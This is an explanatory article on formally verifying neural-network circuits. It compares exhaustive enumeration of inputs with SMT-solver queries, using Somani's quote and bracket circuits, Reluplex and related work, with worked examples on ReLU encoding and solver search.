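# Verifying neural network circuits: when checking every input is enough and when an SMT solver is needed

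## Circuit claims and the two ways of checking them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs from its internal parts. A central object of study is the circuit, a small part of the network that researchers claim produces one particular behaviour even when the rest is switched off. They usually support such a claim with examples and with experiments on a sample of inputs, so an input they didn't test could still be an exception. One way to rule this out is to run the circuit on every input the claim covers. Another is to write the circuit as logical formulas and have a program called an SMT solver search for an exception. The exact form of the claim determines which method can settle it and how much work that takes.

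Most of the circuits discussed here are in Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A Transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the sequence. Its components add to these vectors step by step. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and MLP layers (themselves small networks) transform the vector at a single position. The Transformer uses the last vector, called the final residual, to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary, and predicts the token with the highest score.

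A neural network can be drawn as a graph in which each component is a node and an edge connects two components when the output of one reaches the other. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a circuit as a subgraph of this graph. They let the user choose what counts as a node, such as a single neuron, a whole attention head, or a filter in an image network.

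One example of a circuit is the one a network uses to close a quotation mark. The text contains a string that opens with a single or double quote, and the network has to close it with the same kind. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, and found a circuit for this task with 12 nodes and 9 edges. An MLP layer at the start of the network computes two numbers at the opening quote. The first is positive for either kind of quote, so it marks the quote's position. The second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the text, where its sign shifts the scores towards the single or double closing quote.

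Nodes in that circuit are individual neurons and channels, and every edge is a single nonzero weight. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) reports a quote-closing circuit with only 3 edges in a different, very small model. The nodes in Somani's circuit are much coarser, up to whole attention heads and MLP layers. Because the two edge counts are on different scales, the smaller one does not mean a simpler mechanism.

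### Extraction and ablation

Researchers extract a circuit by removing parts of a network and testing whether the behaviour remains. Hadad and colleagues give the standard greedy procedure, which starts with the whole graph and removes elements one at a time in a fixed order. After each removal, it tests whether what remains still agrees with the full network, and puts the element back if it doesn't. The test can be anything from an average error below some threshold to a formal proof. Gao and colleagues instead trained an on/off switch for every node, penalising both task errors and the number of nodes left on, and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a set average loss.

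Average loss is a weak test of a claim about all inputs, because a circuit can meet its target loss and still close one string with the wrong quote. Claims about an extracted circuit therefore still need checking.

Deleting an edge also requires choosing what the receiving component gets instead. The simplest choice is zero ablation, which sets the deleted contribution to zero. Since Transformer components add their outputs together, this amounts to leaving one term out of a sum. If a head reads 0.7 + 1.2 − 0.4 from three earlier components, deleting the edge from the second leaves it with 0.3. In the quote circuit, if the edge that carries the quote type is deleted, the head can still find the opening quote but has nothing to copy from it. Two texts that differ only in the opening quote then get the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

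Setting a deleted component to zero is convenient but arbitrary. Hadad and colleagues report the objection that the component may never have output zero during training, in which case the experiment shows how the network reacts to an abnormal value. Gao and colleagues avoid this by fixing each deleted node at its average value over the training data, but they don't consider this test conclusive. A stricter standard, causal scrubbing, requires among other things that any node outside the circuit can take any value it had during training without harm, and they found this much harder to satisfy in early results. As a partial safeguard, they also deleted the circuit's few nodes and left the rest of the network alone, and performance collapsed.

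Patching is the general term for setting the parts of a network outside a circuit to chosen values. Any claim about the circuit depends on which values are chosen, since the same subgraph could pass a check with zeros outside it and fail with averages. Somani uses zero ablation, so the results below apply to circuits with everything else set to zero.

### Four claims about a circuit

Somani's small experiments use a Transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, trained on two tasks at once. The first is quote closing. In the second, bracket type, the model similarly chooses the square or curly closing bracket to match the opener. Each task has exactly 128 possible inputs.

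To state a claim about a circuit $C$ precisely, one has to fix three things beforehand. The first is the declared domain $D$, the set of inputs that the claim covers; here it is the 128 inputs of the task. Then there is the projected decision, written $d(C,x)$. It is the highest-scoring token among a few candidates $T$:

$$d(C,x) = \arg\max_{t \in T} C_t(x),$$

where $C_t(x)$ is the score that the circuit gives to token $t$ on input $x$. For quote closing, $T$ holds just the two closing quotes. The rest of the vocabulary plays no part, so if the circuit scored some unrelated word above both quotes, its projected decision would still be one of the quotes. Last comes the reference program $P$, a short symbolic program that returns the correct candidate for each input. For quote closing it has to find the unmatched opener and return the closing quote of the same kind.

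With these in hand, Somani defines four properties. Functional equivalence is agreement with the reference program on the whole domain:

$$\forall x \in D:\quad d(C,x) = P(x).$$

This formula does not include the full network $M$. As Somani notes, a circuit fitted only to $P$ may match it on every input without being the network's own mechanism. Agreement with the network, $d(C,x) = d(M,x)$ for all $x$ in $D$, is a separate condition.

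Invariance concerns pairs of inputs that differ only in ways the task should ignore. Let $R(x,x')$ mean that $x$ and $x'$ are such a pair, say two texts with the same opening quote and different words after it. Then the claim is

$$\forall x,x' \in D:\quad R(x,x') \Rightarrow d(C,x) = d(C,x').$$

This property is weak on its own, because a circuit that outputs "double quote" for every input has it but gets every single-quoted string wrong. Equivalence also implies the property whenever the reference program gives the same output for related inputs, because then $d(C,x) = P(x) = P(x') = d(C,x')$.

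Edge necessity is a claim about the circuit's parts. Write $E$ for the set of its edges and $C \setminus e$ for the circuit with edge $e$ zero-ablated:

$$\forall e \in E\;\; \exists x \in D:\quad d(C,x) \neq d(C \setminus e,\, x).$$

The property holds if, for every edge, deleting that edge changes the decision on at least one input, called a witness. This is a fairly weak requirement, because an edge that matters on only 1 of 128 inputs passes, as does an edge that matters on all of them. The property also doesn't rule out a smaller circuit, built from other edges, that does the same job.

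The last property, final-residual robustness, leaves the input text alone and disturbs a vector inside the network. Let $r(x)$ be the final residual on input $x$, and let $G(r)$ be the projected decision computed from a final residual $r$. Add to $r(x)$ a disturbance $\eta$ that shifts no coordinate by more than $\varepsilon$, which is what the notation $\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ means. The claim is that the decision never changes:

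$$\forall x \in D\;\; \forall \eta:\quad \|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \Rightarrow G(r(x)+\eta) = G(r(x)).$$

Robustness here means that the decision stays the same when the final residual vector moves by at most $\varepsilon$. This does not guarantee the same decision on misspelt or reworded text, which can move the vector much further. The small experiments used $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and Somani reports that the quote circuit (3 edges) and the bracket circuit (6 edges) satisfied all four properties.

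### Running everything, or searching for a violation

Enumeration runs the circuit on every input in $D$ and compares each decision with what the claim requires. Checking equivalence on the quote task takes 128 runs and 128 comparisons with $P$. If all of them agree, the claim is true of that circuit on that domain, with no statistics involved. If one disagrees, that input is a counterexample. The method requires no understanding of the circuit's internal arithmetic, only the ability to run it. However, the domain must be finite and small enough to run through. With a vocabulary of 32 tokens, there are already more than a billion different sequences of length six. The disturbances $\eta$ in the robustness claim form a continuum, so they cannot be enumerated.

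SMT solving treats the inputs as unknowns instead of listing them. It grew out of a simpler problem called SAT, which is to find values that make a formula true when the formula is built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models via Certificate Synthesis* (2023) gives the example $(x_0 \lor x_1) \land (\lnot x_0 \lor \lnot x_2)$, which is true when $x_0$ and $x_1$ are true and $x_2$ is false. SMT, short for satisfiability modulo theories, also allows the formula to contain statements from a background theory such as arithmetic, for instance $x + 3y + z \le 10$. A formula is satisfiable if some values make it true, in which case the solver can return them, and unsatisfiable otherwise. Since a neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, one can often write it as such a formula, with its inputs and internal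 values as the unknowns.

A solver looks for one solution, and most of the claims above are about all inputs. The way round this is to ask for a violation. A statement holds for every $x$ exactly when no $x$ breaks it or, as Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, puts it in the language of logic, a formula is valid if and only if its negation is unsatisfiable. So to prove equivalence one gives the solver the opposite claim:

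$$\exists x \in D:\quad d(C,x) \neq P(x).$$

If the query is satisfiable, the solution is an input on which the circuit and the program disagree. If it is unsatisfiable, no such input exists in the domain, which proves that the two are equivalent there. This proof relies on the solver being sound, meaning that it never returns "unsatisfiable" when a solution exists. A verifier may also return "unknown", meaning that it has found neither a proof nor a violation. Hadad and colleagues describe neural network verification in general in the same terms, as stating which inputs are allowed and which outputs would be unsafe, then asking whether any allowed input leads to an unsafe output.

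An SMT solver is most clearly useful for continuous quantities. For example, suppose a toy circuit chooses the double quote as long as the gap between its two scores is positive, and a disturbance $\eta$ changes the gap to $0.5 + 3\eta$. To check robustness for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, we ask the solver for an $\eta$ with $-0.01 \le \eta \le 0.01$ and $0.5 + 3\eta \le 0$. None exists, because the gap never falls below 0.47. This single query covers infinitely many disturbances. Running the circuit on particular values of $\eta$ could not do so without a further argument about the values in between.

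For edge necessity, the meanings of the solver's answers are reversed. The claim for a single edge is that it affects the decision on at least one input, so one can give the claim to the solver directly. "Satisfiable" confirms the claim, and the solution is the witness. "Unsatisfiable" would mean that the edge never affects the decision on this domain.

### Which claims Somani gives to the solver

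Somani's paper has two versions, from May and July 2026, and the May version divides the four properties between the two methods. Each task has 128 inputs, so running them all is enough to settle equivalence. Somani acknowledges this and treats the solver's agreement on equivalence mainly as a check that the extraction and the translation into formulas were correct. The case for the solver rests on searching for witnesses to edge necessity and on checking robustness, where the disturbances form a continuum.

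The May version's stated reason for using SMT is that claims of all these kinds can be written in one language and submitted to the same tool. This is convenient, particularly for someone who wants to check several properties of one circuit and get a concrete example of each failure. It does not establish that those two claims require a solver, and a simpler method might reach the same verdicts. That possibility became more pressing with the July revision, in which a circuit from a GPT-2-sized model passed all four checks with no measurable time spent on solver search.

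The two claims are also assigned to the solver for different reasons. Robustness is assigned to it because $\eta$ ranges over a continuum. Edge necessity is assigned to it because the claim contains the words "there is", although the input in question comes from the same 128 that enumeration handles easily. So before choosing a method for checking a claim about a circuit, it helps to identify whether each variable ranges over a short list, a finite set too large to enumerate, or a continuum. It also helps to identify whether the claim has to hold for all of those values or only for some value among them.

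## Checking every input on a finite list

When every variable in a claim ranges over a short list, going through the list settles the claim. For functional equivalence the only variable is the input $x$, so the whole procedure is one loop:

1. Write out the declared domain $D$ as a list and delete any duplicates.
2. Take the next input $x$, run the circuit on it with everything outside the circuit set to zero, and read off the scores of the candidate tokens in $T$.
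3. Take the highest-scoring candidate. This is the projected decision $d(C,x)$.
4. Compute $P(x)$ with the reference program. If it differs from $d(C,x)$, stop and report $x$ as a counterexample.
5. If the list runs out without a mismatch, report that $C$ and $P$ are equivalent on $D$.

Deleting duplicates in step 1 guards against a list that covers less than it seems to. Suppose a dataset's 128 rows are 16 prompts, each repeated eight times. A circuit that is right on every row has passed only 16 distinct tests, and the loop's output doesn't show this. The proof is still valid, but only for a domain one-eighth of the claimed size. It helps to work out beforehand how many inputs the domain should contain and compare that number with the length of the deduplicated list.

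Step 3 needs a rule for ties, chosen beforehand. A badly broken circuit may give both closing quotes the same score on every input. If the code then picks whichever candidate comes first, the circuit looks correct on every input where that candidate is the right answer.

For a yes-or-no verdict, the loop can stop at the first mismatch. Running it over all of $D$ and counting the mismatches gives the circuit's exact accuracy there.

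### Why a completed run is a proof

A statement about all 128 inputs of the quote task is shorthand for 128 statements joined by "and":

$$\forall x \in D:\ d(C,x) = P(x) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d(C,x_1) = P(x_1)\ \land\ \dots\ \land\ d(C,x_{128}) = P(x_{128}).$$

Each statement on the right is a finite calculation, and the loop does all of them. Nothing remains to generalise to.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, state this as a theorem. They trained 151 small Transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63, which gives $64^4$ or about 16.8 million possible inputs. Their brute-force program runs a model on every input and returns the fraction it gets right. The theorem is that the model's true accuracy is at least the number the program returns. Its proof takes one line because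 the two quantities are equal by definition. The complete proof for a particular model also includes the record of the program's run, which takes roughly $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and makes up almost all of the proof's length. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy, and each model's figure is exact.

If a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra is often quoted as saying that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, but *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he allowed for this exception in the same essay.

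Even a very large sample can miss errors that checking a complete list would find. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a two-layer Transformer to add pairs of 5-digit numbers and found no errors in a million questions, out of ten billion possible ones. If the million were a uniform random draw, a model that got three questions in a million wrong, or 30,000 of the ten billion, would still have about a 5% chance of passing.

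Besides testing a sample, Quirke and his co-authors added rare cases to the training data and studied how the model handles carries of each length, because they knew which kinds of questions were likely to cause errors. An earlier one-layer model was about 99% accurate but failed when a carry had to run through three or more digits. In 55555 + 44445, a carry starts in the last digit and runs through all five. Quirke and his co-authors put such cases at 0.002% of questions, though a direct count gives 0.0045% (the last digits must produce a carry, with probability 0.45, and each of the other four pairs must sum to exactly nine). Their title calls the circuits "verified", which they define as having supporting empirical evidence. That is a reasonable standard for ten billion possible inputs, but it is weaker than checking every input.

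### Invariance without comparing pairs

Checking invariance seems to require more computation, because the claim is about pairs of inputs. There are $128 \times 127 / 2 = 8{,}128$ pairs among 128 inputs, and for each pair a naive program would decide whether the two inputs are related and run the circuit on both.

Those repeated runs are unnecessary because the decision on an input doesn't depend on which pair it appears in. Each input can be run once and the 128 decisions stored in a table. If "related" is an equivalence relation, the pairwise comparisons are unnecessary too. An equivalence relation divides the domain into classes, and two inputs are related exactly when they are in the same class. For quote closing, the classes would be texts that open with a single quote and texts that open with a double quote. The claim then becomes that all inputs in the same class get the same decision.

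The program stores one decision per class. For each input, it works out the class and runs the circuit. If the class has no stored decision yet, the program stores the circuit's decision and the input that produced it. Otherwise, it compares the new decision with the stored one. If they differ, the program has found a counterexample: two texts from the same class that get different answers. With two classes, this takes 128 runs and 126 comparisons.

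Some natural relations are not equivalence relations. Suppose two texts are related when they differ in at most one filler word. Text A may be one word away from B, and B one word away from C, while A and C differ in two words. But if A and B get the same answer, and so do B and C, then A and C must as well. So one can group all inputs linked by chains of related pairs and check that each group has one answer. This is equivalent to the original claim, provided that every text in each chain belongs to $D$.

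A researcher can also define the relation by listing the related pairs. The list is then part of the claim. The check does not cover a variation that no pair shows and no chain of pairs connects.

If a circuit is equivalent to the quote-closing program, it is also invariant to the irrelevant words. A separate invariance check is therefore mainly useful when there is no reference program, or when the circuit has failed the equivalence check and one wants to know whether the irrelevant words caused the failure.

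### What enumeration costs

The cost of either check is the number of inputs times the cost of one run:

$$\text{cost} = |D| \times c_{\text{run}}.$$

Computing $P(x)$ and comparing two tokens adds very little time. Stopping at the first counterexample saves work only when the claim is false, because confirming a true claim requires checking every input on the list.

The formula contains no term for how hard the circuit is to reason about, so enumeration can be much faster than more sophisticated methods. Jia and Rinard (2021) demonstrated this in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, using networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. The inputs are a distance, two angles and two speeds, all continuous. Jia and Rinard added a step that rounds each measurement to the nearest value on a grid before it reaches the network, and they keep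 this step when the network is in use. The network can therefore receive only $32 \times 41 \times 41 \times 4 \times 4 = 860{,}672$ different inputs.

Running all of these took 0.38 seconds for a small network and 0.87 seconds for a larger one. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses a network's internal computation over continuous ranges of inputs, took 0.62 seconds to check one safety property of the small network and 171 seconds for the larger one. Moving to the larger network therefore multiplied ReluVal's time by about 275 and the enumeration time by a little over 2. The comparison somewhat favours enumeration, because ReluVal has to account for all the values between grid points. The rounding step removes those values from the problem but makes the controller slightly coarser.

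Two other advantages of Jia and Rinard's example carry over to circuits. One pass over the inputs produces a table that researchers can use for several checks, so they can test both equivalence and invariance from the same 128 runs, though testing edge necessity requires further runs with edges deleted. The check can also use the same code that will run in practice, including its rounding errors.

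Checking every input becomes impractical when there are too many. With a vocabulary of $v$ tokens there are $v^n$ sequences of length $n$, so each extra position multiplies the work by $v$. Jia and Rinard's larger network processed about a million inputs per second on one processor core. The table applies that speed to other domains.

| Domain | Number of inputs | Time at a million runs per second |
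|---|---|---|
| Quote closing, small model | 128 | about 0.1 milliseconds |
| Aircraft grid | 860,672 | 0.9 seconds |
| 32 tokens, length 8 | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 13 days |
| 32 tokens, length 10 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 36 years |
| GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, length 3 | $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 4 years |

The four-year estimate in the last row is far too low. GPT-2 has over a thousand times as many parameters as the aircraft network, so it would run much more slowly on the same hardware. Three tokens are also hardly enough for a quoted string, and adding a fourth would raise the time from four years to about 200,000.

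Gross and colleagues reached this limit with a one-layer model. They considered brute force feasible only for sequences up to length 4. A fifth position would have raised the number of inputs from 16.8 million to 1.07 billion for each of the 151 models.

When the inputs can't be listed, researchers usually use the circuit's structure to cover many inputs with one calculation. They can also declare a smaller domain by choosing a few sentence templates, varying a few words in each, and enumerating the results. Somani's quote and bracket tasks are deliberately small in this way.

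### The two small circuits

Before using a solver, Somani ran the 3-edge quote circuit and the 6-edge bracket circuit in PyTorch, the software library the model runs in. Each circuit passed on all 128 of its inputs, which already established equivalence.

Somani acknowledges that the PyTorch run had already answered the question by that point. He describes finite-domain equivalence as a sanity check on the extraction and the encoding.

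Extraction can drop an edge that the behaviour needs. The circuit would then disagree with the reference program on some input, and the PyTorch run would find the disagreement. The encoding can introduce separate errors, because the solver works on an exported copy of the PyTorch model, written as formulas over exact numbers. A transposed weight matrix or a mishandled case in an activation function would make the copy compute something else. If the copy and the original disagree on any of the 128 decisions, the translation contains a mistake.

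This check is useful but coarse. It compares only which of two candidates scored higher, so a copy whose scores are slightly wrong could match on all 128 inputs. Such errors wouldn't matter for equivalence, but they could for robustness, where the verdict depends on how far apart the scores are.

Somani trained the full model until it picked the right candidate every time on both tasks. If that perfect score covers all 128 inputs, a circuit that agrees with the reference program on all of them also agrees with the full model, so the condition $d(C,x) = d(M,x)$ needs no separate check for these two tasks. On a task where the model makes mistakes, one would also have to run the model on every input to check this condition.

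### Exact on the list, wrong on new prompts

Each of these proofs covers only the 128 inputs on its list, and agreement on one set of inputs does not guarantee agreement on another. Somani tested whether a short symbolic program describes behaviour derived from a quote circuit. The program matched that behaviour on every example in the dataset used to choose it. The solver then searched a bounded domain of token sequences and found a three-token input on which the two disagreed, a double quote between two exclamation marks. The original behaviour was to choose the single quote, while the program chose the double. This one input refutes equivalence on any domain that contains it.

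Circuit extraction can easily produce the same sort of failure. Consider a greedy search that deletes an edge whenever the circuit stays correct on every prompt on a list. Suppose that in all of those prompts the opening bracket is within ten tokens of the end, and that one edge matters only when the bracket is further back. The search will delete that edge, because the circuit gets every listed prompt right without it. The finished circuit is correct on the whole list by construction, so its perfect score is very weak evidence about longer prompts. The more edges the search deletes, the more chances it has had to delete one that matters only on longer prompts.

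Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found that circuits in trained language models often depend on the prompts used to find them. They wrote several variants of each of four common tasks, for example by changing a sentence from active to passive or adding another person to it. In GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they extracted a circuit using one variant and tested it on another. They measured faithfulness, which is based on the gap between the scores of the correct answer and a wrong one. A circuit gets 1 if it reproduces the full model's gap and 0 if it does no better than a model with every component ablated.

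In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did each circuit work on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and has to say what is in a particular box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. These results show that a good score on one list of prompts can be weak evidence about another, even within the same task. They can't be converted into counts of wrong decisions, because Rai and colleagues measured average score gaps and kept a fixed share of the model's edges.

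Putting both kinds of prompt on the list solves the problem for equivalence, because enumeration can still decide the claim over the larger set of inputs. But it can make the circuit harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task and extracted one circuit from the combined dataset. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, about as good as or better than that of circuits found on each task alone. Yet the circuit extracted from addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the box circuit.

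The mixed circuit is mostly two mechanisms side by side, which can't be seen from its scores. Such a circuit would pass enumeration if it chose the right answer on every input, because equivalence depends only on the circuit's decisions, not on how many different routes through the network produce them.

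## Turning a circuit into a solver query

When checking every input is impractical, an SMT solver can search for a violation instead. This first requires rewriting the circuit as formulas whose solutions are exactly the computations the circuit can perform.

### Writing a circuit as formulas

The translation introduces a variable for each number that the circuit computes between input and output, along with a formula that ties the variable to earlier ones. Most of these numbers are weighted sums, which become linear equations. If a neuron receives $u$ and $v$ with weights 2 and −3 and then adds 1, the equation is

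$$a = 2u - 3v + 1.$$

The weights are constants from the trained model, so this equation never multiplies one unknown by another. Adding a component's output to the vector at some position gives more equations of the same kind, and zero-ablating an edge removes a term from those equations.

The neuron then applies an activation function to $a$. The most common one in this field is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A single linear equation can't describe it, but two can if each comes with a condition:

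$$(a \ge 0 \land b = a)\ \lor\ (a \le 0 \land b = 0).$$

Somani uses LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a constant $\alpha$, so the second half becomes $a \le 0 \land b = \alpha a$. Both halves allow $a = 0$, but the overlap doesn't matter because both give $b = 0$ there.

Tokens need a different encoding because they aren't numbers. With a vocabulary of 32 tokens, each position can have 32 true-or-false variables, exactly one of which is true. For each variable, another formula sets the input vector at that position to the model's stored vector for the corresponding token if the variable is true. Six positions then need 192 variables instead of a list of more than a billion sequences.

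One more formula encodes the violation. In the quote task, if the reference program returns the double quote, the circuit is wrong when the single quote's score is at least as high, so a tie counts as a mistake. With several wrong candidates, the violation is that at least one of them scores at least as high as the right one. The solver receives all of these formulas joined by "and", and any solution is a complete run of the circuit that ends in a wrong decision.

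### A worked example

Take a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - 0.5, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The claim is that $h(x) > 0$ on the whole interval. Both endpoints pass, since $h(-1) = h(1) = 0.5$.

To check the claim with a solver, we introduce $a_1$ and $b_1$ for the input and output of one ReLU and $a_2$ and $b_2$ for the other. The query is then

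$$a_1 = x,\quad a_2 = -x,\quad b_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1),\quad b_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_2),$$
$$h = b_1 + b_2 - 0.5,\quad -1 \le x \le 1,\quad h \le 0.$$

The final inequality encodes the violation. Each of the two ReLUs is either active (it passes its input through) or inactive (it outputs zero), so there are four combinations.

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Possible values of x | h(x) | Values of x with h ≤ 0 |
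|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | x − 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | −x − 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 |
| active | active | only 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The last two rows contain only the point $x = 0$, which the other rows already cover. That leaves two cases, $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$. In the case $x \ge 0$, the solver has to find a number between 0 and 0.5, and $x = 0$ works. So the query is satisfiable, and the claim is false because $h(0) = -0.5$. Every other $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5 is also a counterexample, and which one a solver returns depends on how it searches.

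Replacing −0.5 with +0.1 makes the query unsatisfiable. If $x \ge 0$, then $h(x) = x + 0.1$, and a violation would need $x \le -0.1$. If $x \le 0$, then $h(x) = -x + 0.1$, and a violation would need $x \ge 0.1$. Each requirement contradicts the condition of its case. Since the two cases cover the whole interval, the claim holds for every real number in it.

Testing more points does not replace this argument, because failures can fall between the points. With −0.001 as the constant, the solver still has only two cases to consider, but the claim fails only when $x$ is within 0.001 of zero. If we test 1,000 evenly spaced points from −1 to 1, the two closest to zero are at about ±0.001001, so all 1,000 pass.

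### How a solver searches the cases

A circuit with $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ combinations of cases. Solvers try to avoid going through them all by dividing the work between two programs. One is a SAT solver, which treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and chooses which ones to assume. The other checks whether any numbers satisfy all the assumed inequalities.

Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, illustrate this with a small query for Z3, a widely used SMT solver:

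$$(x < 0) \land (y < 0) \land \big((x + y > 0) \lor (x \cdot y < 0)\big).$$

The SAT solver has to make $x < 0$ and $y < 0$ true, and the arithmetic program finds no conflict between them. The SAT solver then tries $x + y > 0$. The arithmetic program reports a conflict, since two negative numbers can't have a positive sum. The SAT solver backtracks and tries the only alternative, $x \cdot y < 0$, which also conflicts. No choices remain, so Z3 returns "unsatisfiable".

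A single conflict can rule out many combinations of ReLU states. If a circuit's third ReLU can't be active while its eighth is inactive, the solver can discard the quarter of all combinations that contain that pair of states.

For linear formulas, the arithmetic program usually uses the simplex method, which starts from some assignment of values and repeatedly corrects a variable that is outside its allowed range. Together, the SAT solver and simplex can decide any claim about a ReLU network that linear inequalities can express. But according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, this approach has not scaled to large networks, because the SAT solver may try every combination of ReLU states and call simplex each time.

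Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) designed *Reluplex* to delay these choices. It extends simplex so that a ReLU's input and output may temporarily disagree, just as ordinary simplex lets a variable temporarily leave its range. Their worked example uses the same two ReLUs as $h$ without the constant, so the output is $y = b_1 + b_2$. The query asks for an input between 0 and 1 with an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero, and Reluplex proceeds as follows:

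1. The output is too small, so it sets $y$ to 0.5.
2. Now $y = b_1 + b_2$ fails, so it raises $b_1$ to 0.5.
3. Now $b_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1)$ fails because $a_1$ is still 0, so it raises $a_1$ to 0.5.
4. Now $a_1 = x$ fails, so it sets $x$ to 0.5.
5. Now $a_2 = -x$ fails, so it sets $a_2$ to −0.5. The output $b_2 = 0$ is already correct for this input.

Everything now holds, and Reluplex has found a solution without ever splitting a ReLU into cases. (Katz and colleagues describe the network as returning its input unchanged. Their equations actually give $|x|$, which is the same thing between 0 and 1.)

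Reluplex splits a ReLU if repairs to it keep failing, which in the experiments meant after five attempts. It also narrows the ranges of variables, which can show whether a ReLU is active or inactive without a split. For example, if $x$ lies between 0.2 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ must be active and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ inactive. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the narrower ranges often determined all the rest.

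Katz et al. tested Reluplex on 45 collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and so about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations of on and off states. Proving one property for 41 of the networks took about 1.5 million splits in total and four and a half days. The other four networks timed out. Reluplex avoided most of the search on the 41 networks it finished, but four and a half days is still a long time for networks of this size.

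Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit per query. Z3 and CVC4 solved none of them, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds. The comparison somewhat favors Reluplex, because it used floating-point arithmetic while the SMT solvers used slower exact arithmetic. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the tools prove that no solution exists.

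### Why the worst case stays exponential

Katz and colleagues also argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and a fast method for finding solutions would give fast methods for many other hard problems, including SAT. Nobody knows of such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Checking a proposed counterexample only takes one run of the network. To show that finding one is hard, Katz and colleagues translate SAT formulas into networks. For three inputs that are each 0 or 1, they compute

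$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)),$$

which is 1 if at least one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. This one ReLU therefore computes "or". Adding up $n$ such outputs and requiring the total to be $n$ gives "and", so a verifier that was fast on every network could solve SAT quickly too.

The result is correct, but the original proof was not. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in both halves of it. One problem is easy to see. The inputs of a real network can take any value between 0 and 1, so the proof adds a gadget that is meant to force each one close to 0 or 1. It requires

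$$\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$$

to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$. But at $x = 0.5$ both terms are zero for any small $\epsilon$, so the gadget lets 0.5 through. Requiring $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x) = 0.5$ would work, since between 0 and 1 this holds only at the two ends.

Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so a solver may be slow even on a shallow circuit. The number of ReLUs whose state is still undecided matters more than depth, and it depends on both the circuit and the range of inputs in the claim.

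### Attention, normalisation and harder arithmetic

Transformers contain operations that ReLU networks don't have, and some of them need a harder kind of arithmetic. An attention head gives each position it reads a score, then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Somani's models do this with sparsemax, which subtracts a common threshold $\tau$ from all the scores and replaces negative results with zero:

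$$p_i = \max(s_i - \tau,\ 0), \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1.$$

For scores of 0.6, 0.2 and −1, sparsemax has a threshold $\tau$ of −0.1 and gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. In a solver query, sparsemax adds one unknown, $\tau$, and one ReLU per position, so it stays within linear arithmetic with cases.

The difficulty is in how the head computes the scores. Each score is the dot product $q_1k_1 + q_2k_2 + \dots$ of a query vector $q$ at the current position and a key vector $k$ at a position the head reads. If the input is unknown, both vectors are unknown too, so the formula multiplies unknowns together. The head also multiplies unknowns when it weights the value vector it copies from each position by that position's attention weight. Somani points out that sparsemax removes neither kind of product.

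Formulas with such products belong to nonlinear real arithmetic. This theory is still decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right answer eventually. The best-known one is cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which divides the space of possible values into regions where each polynomial is positive, negative or zero throughout. Its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of unknowns $n$, so it can grow like $2^{2^n}$. This value is about 4 billion for five unknowns and has 309 digits for ten.

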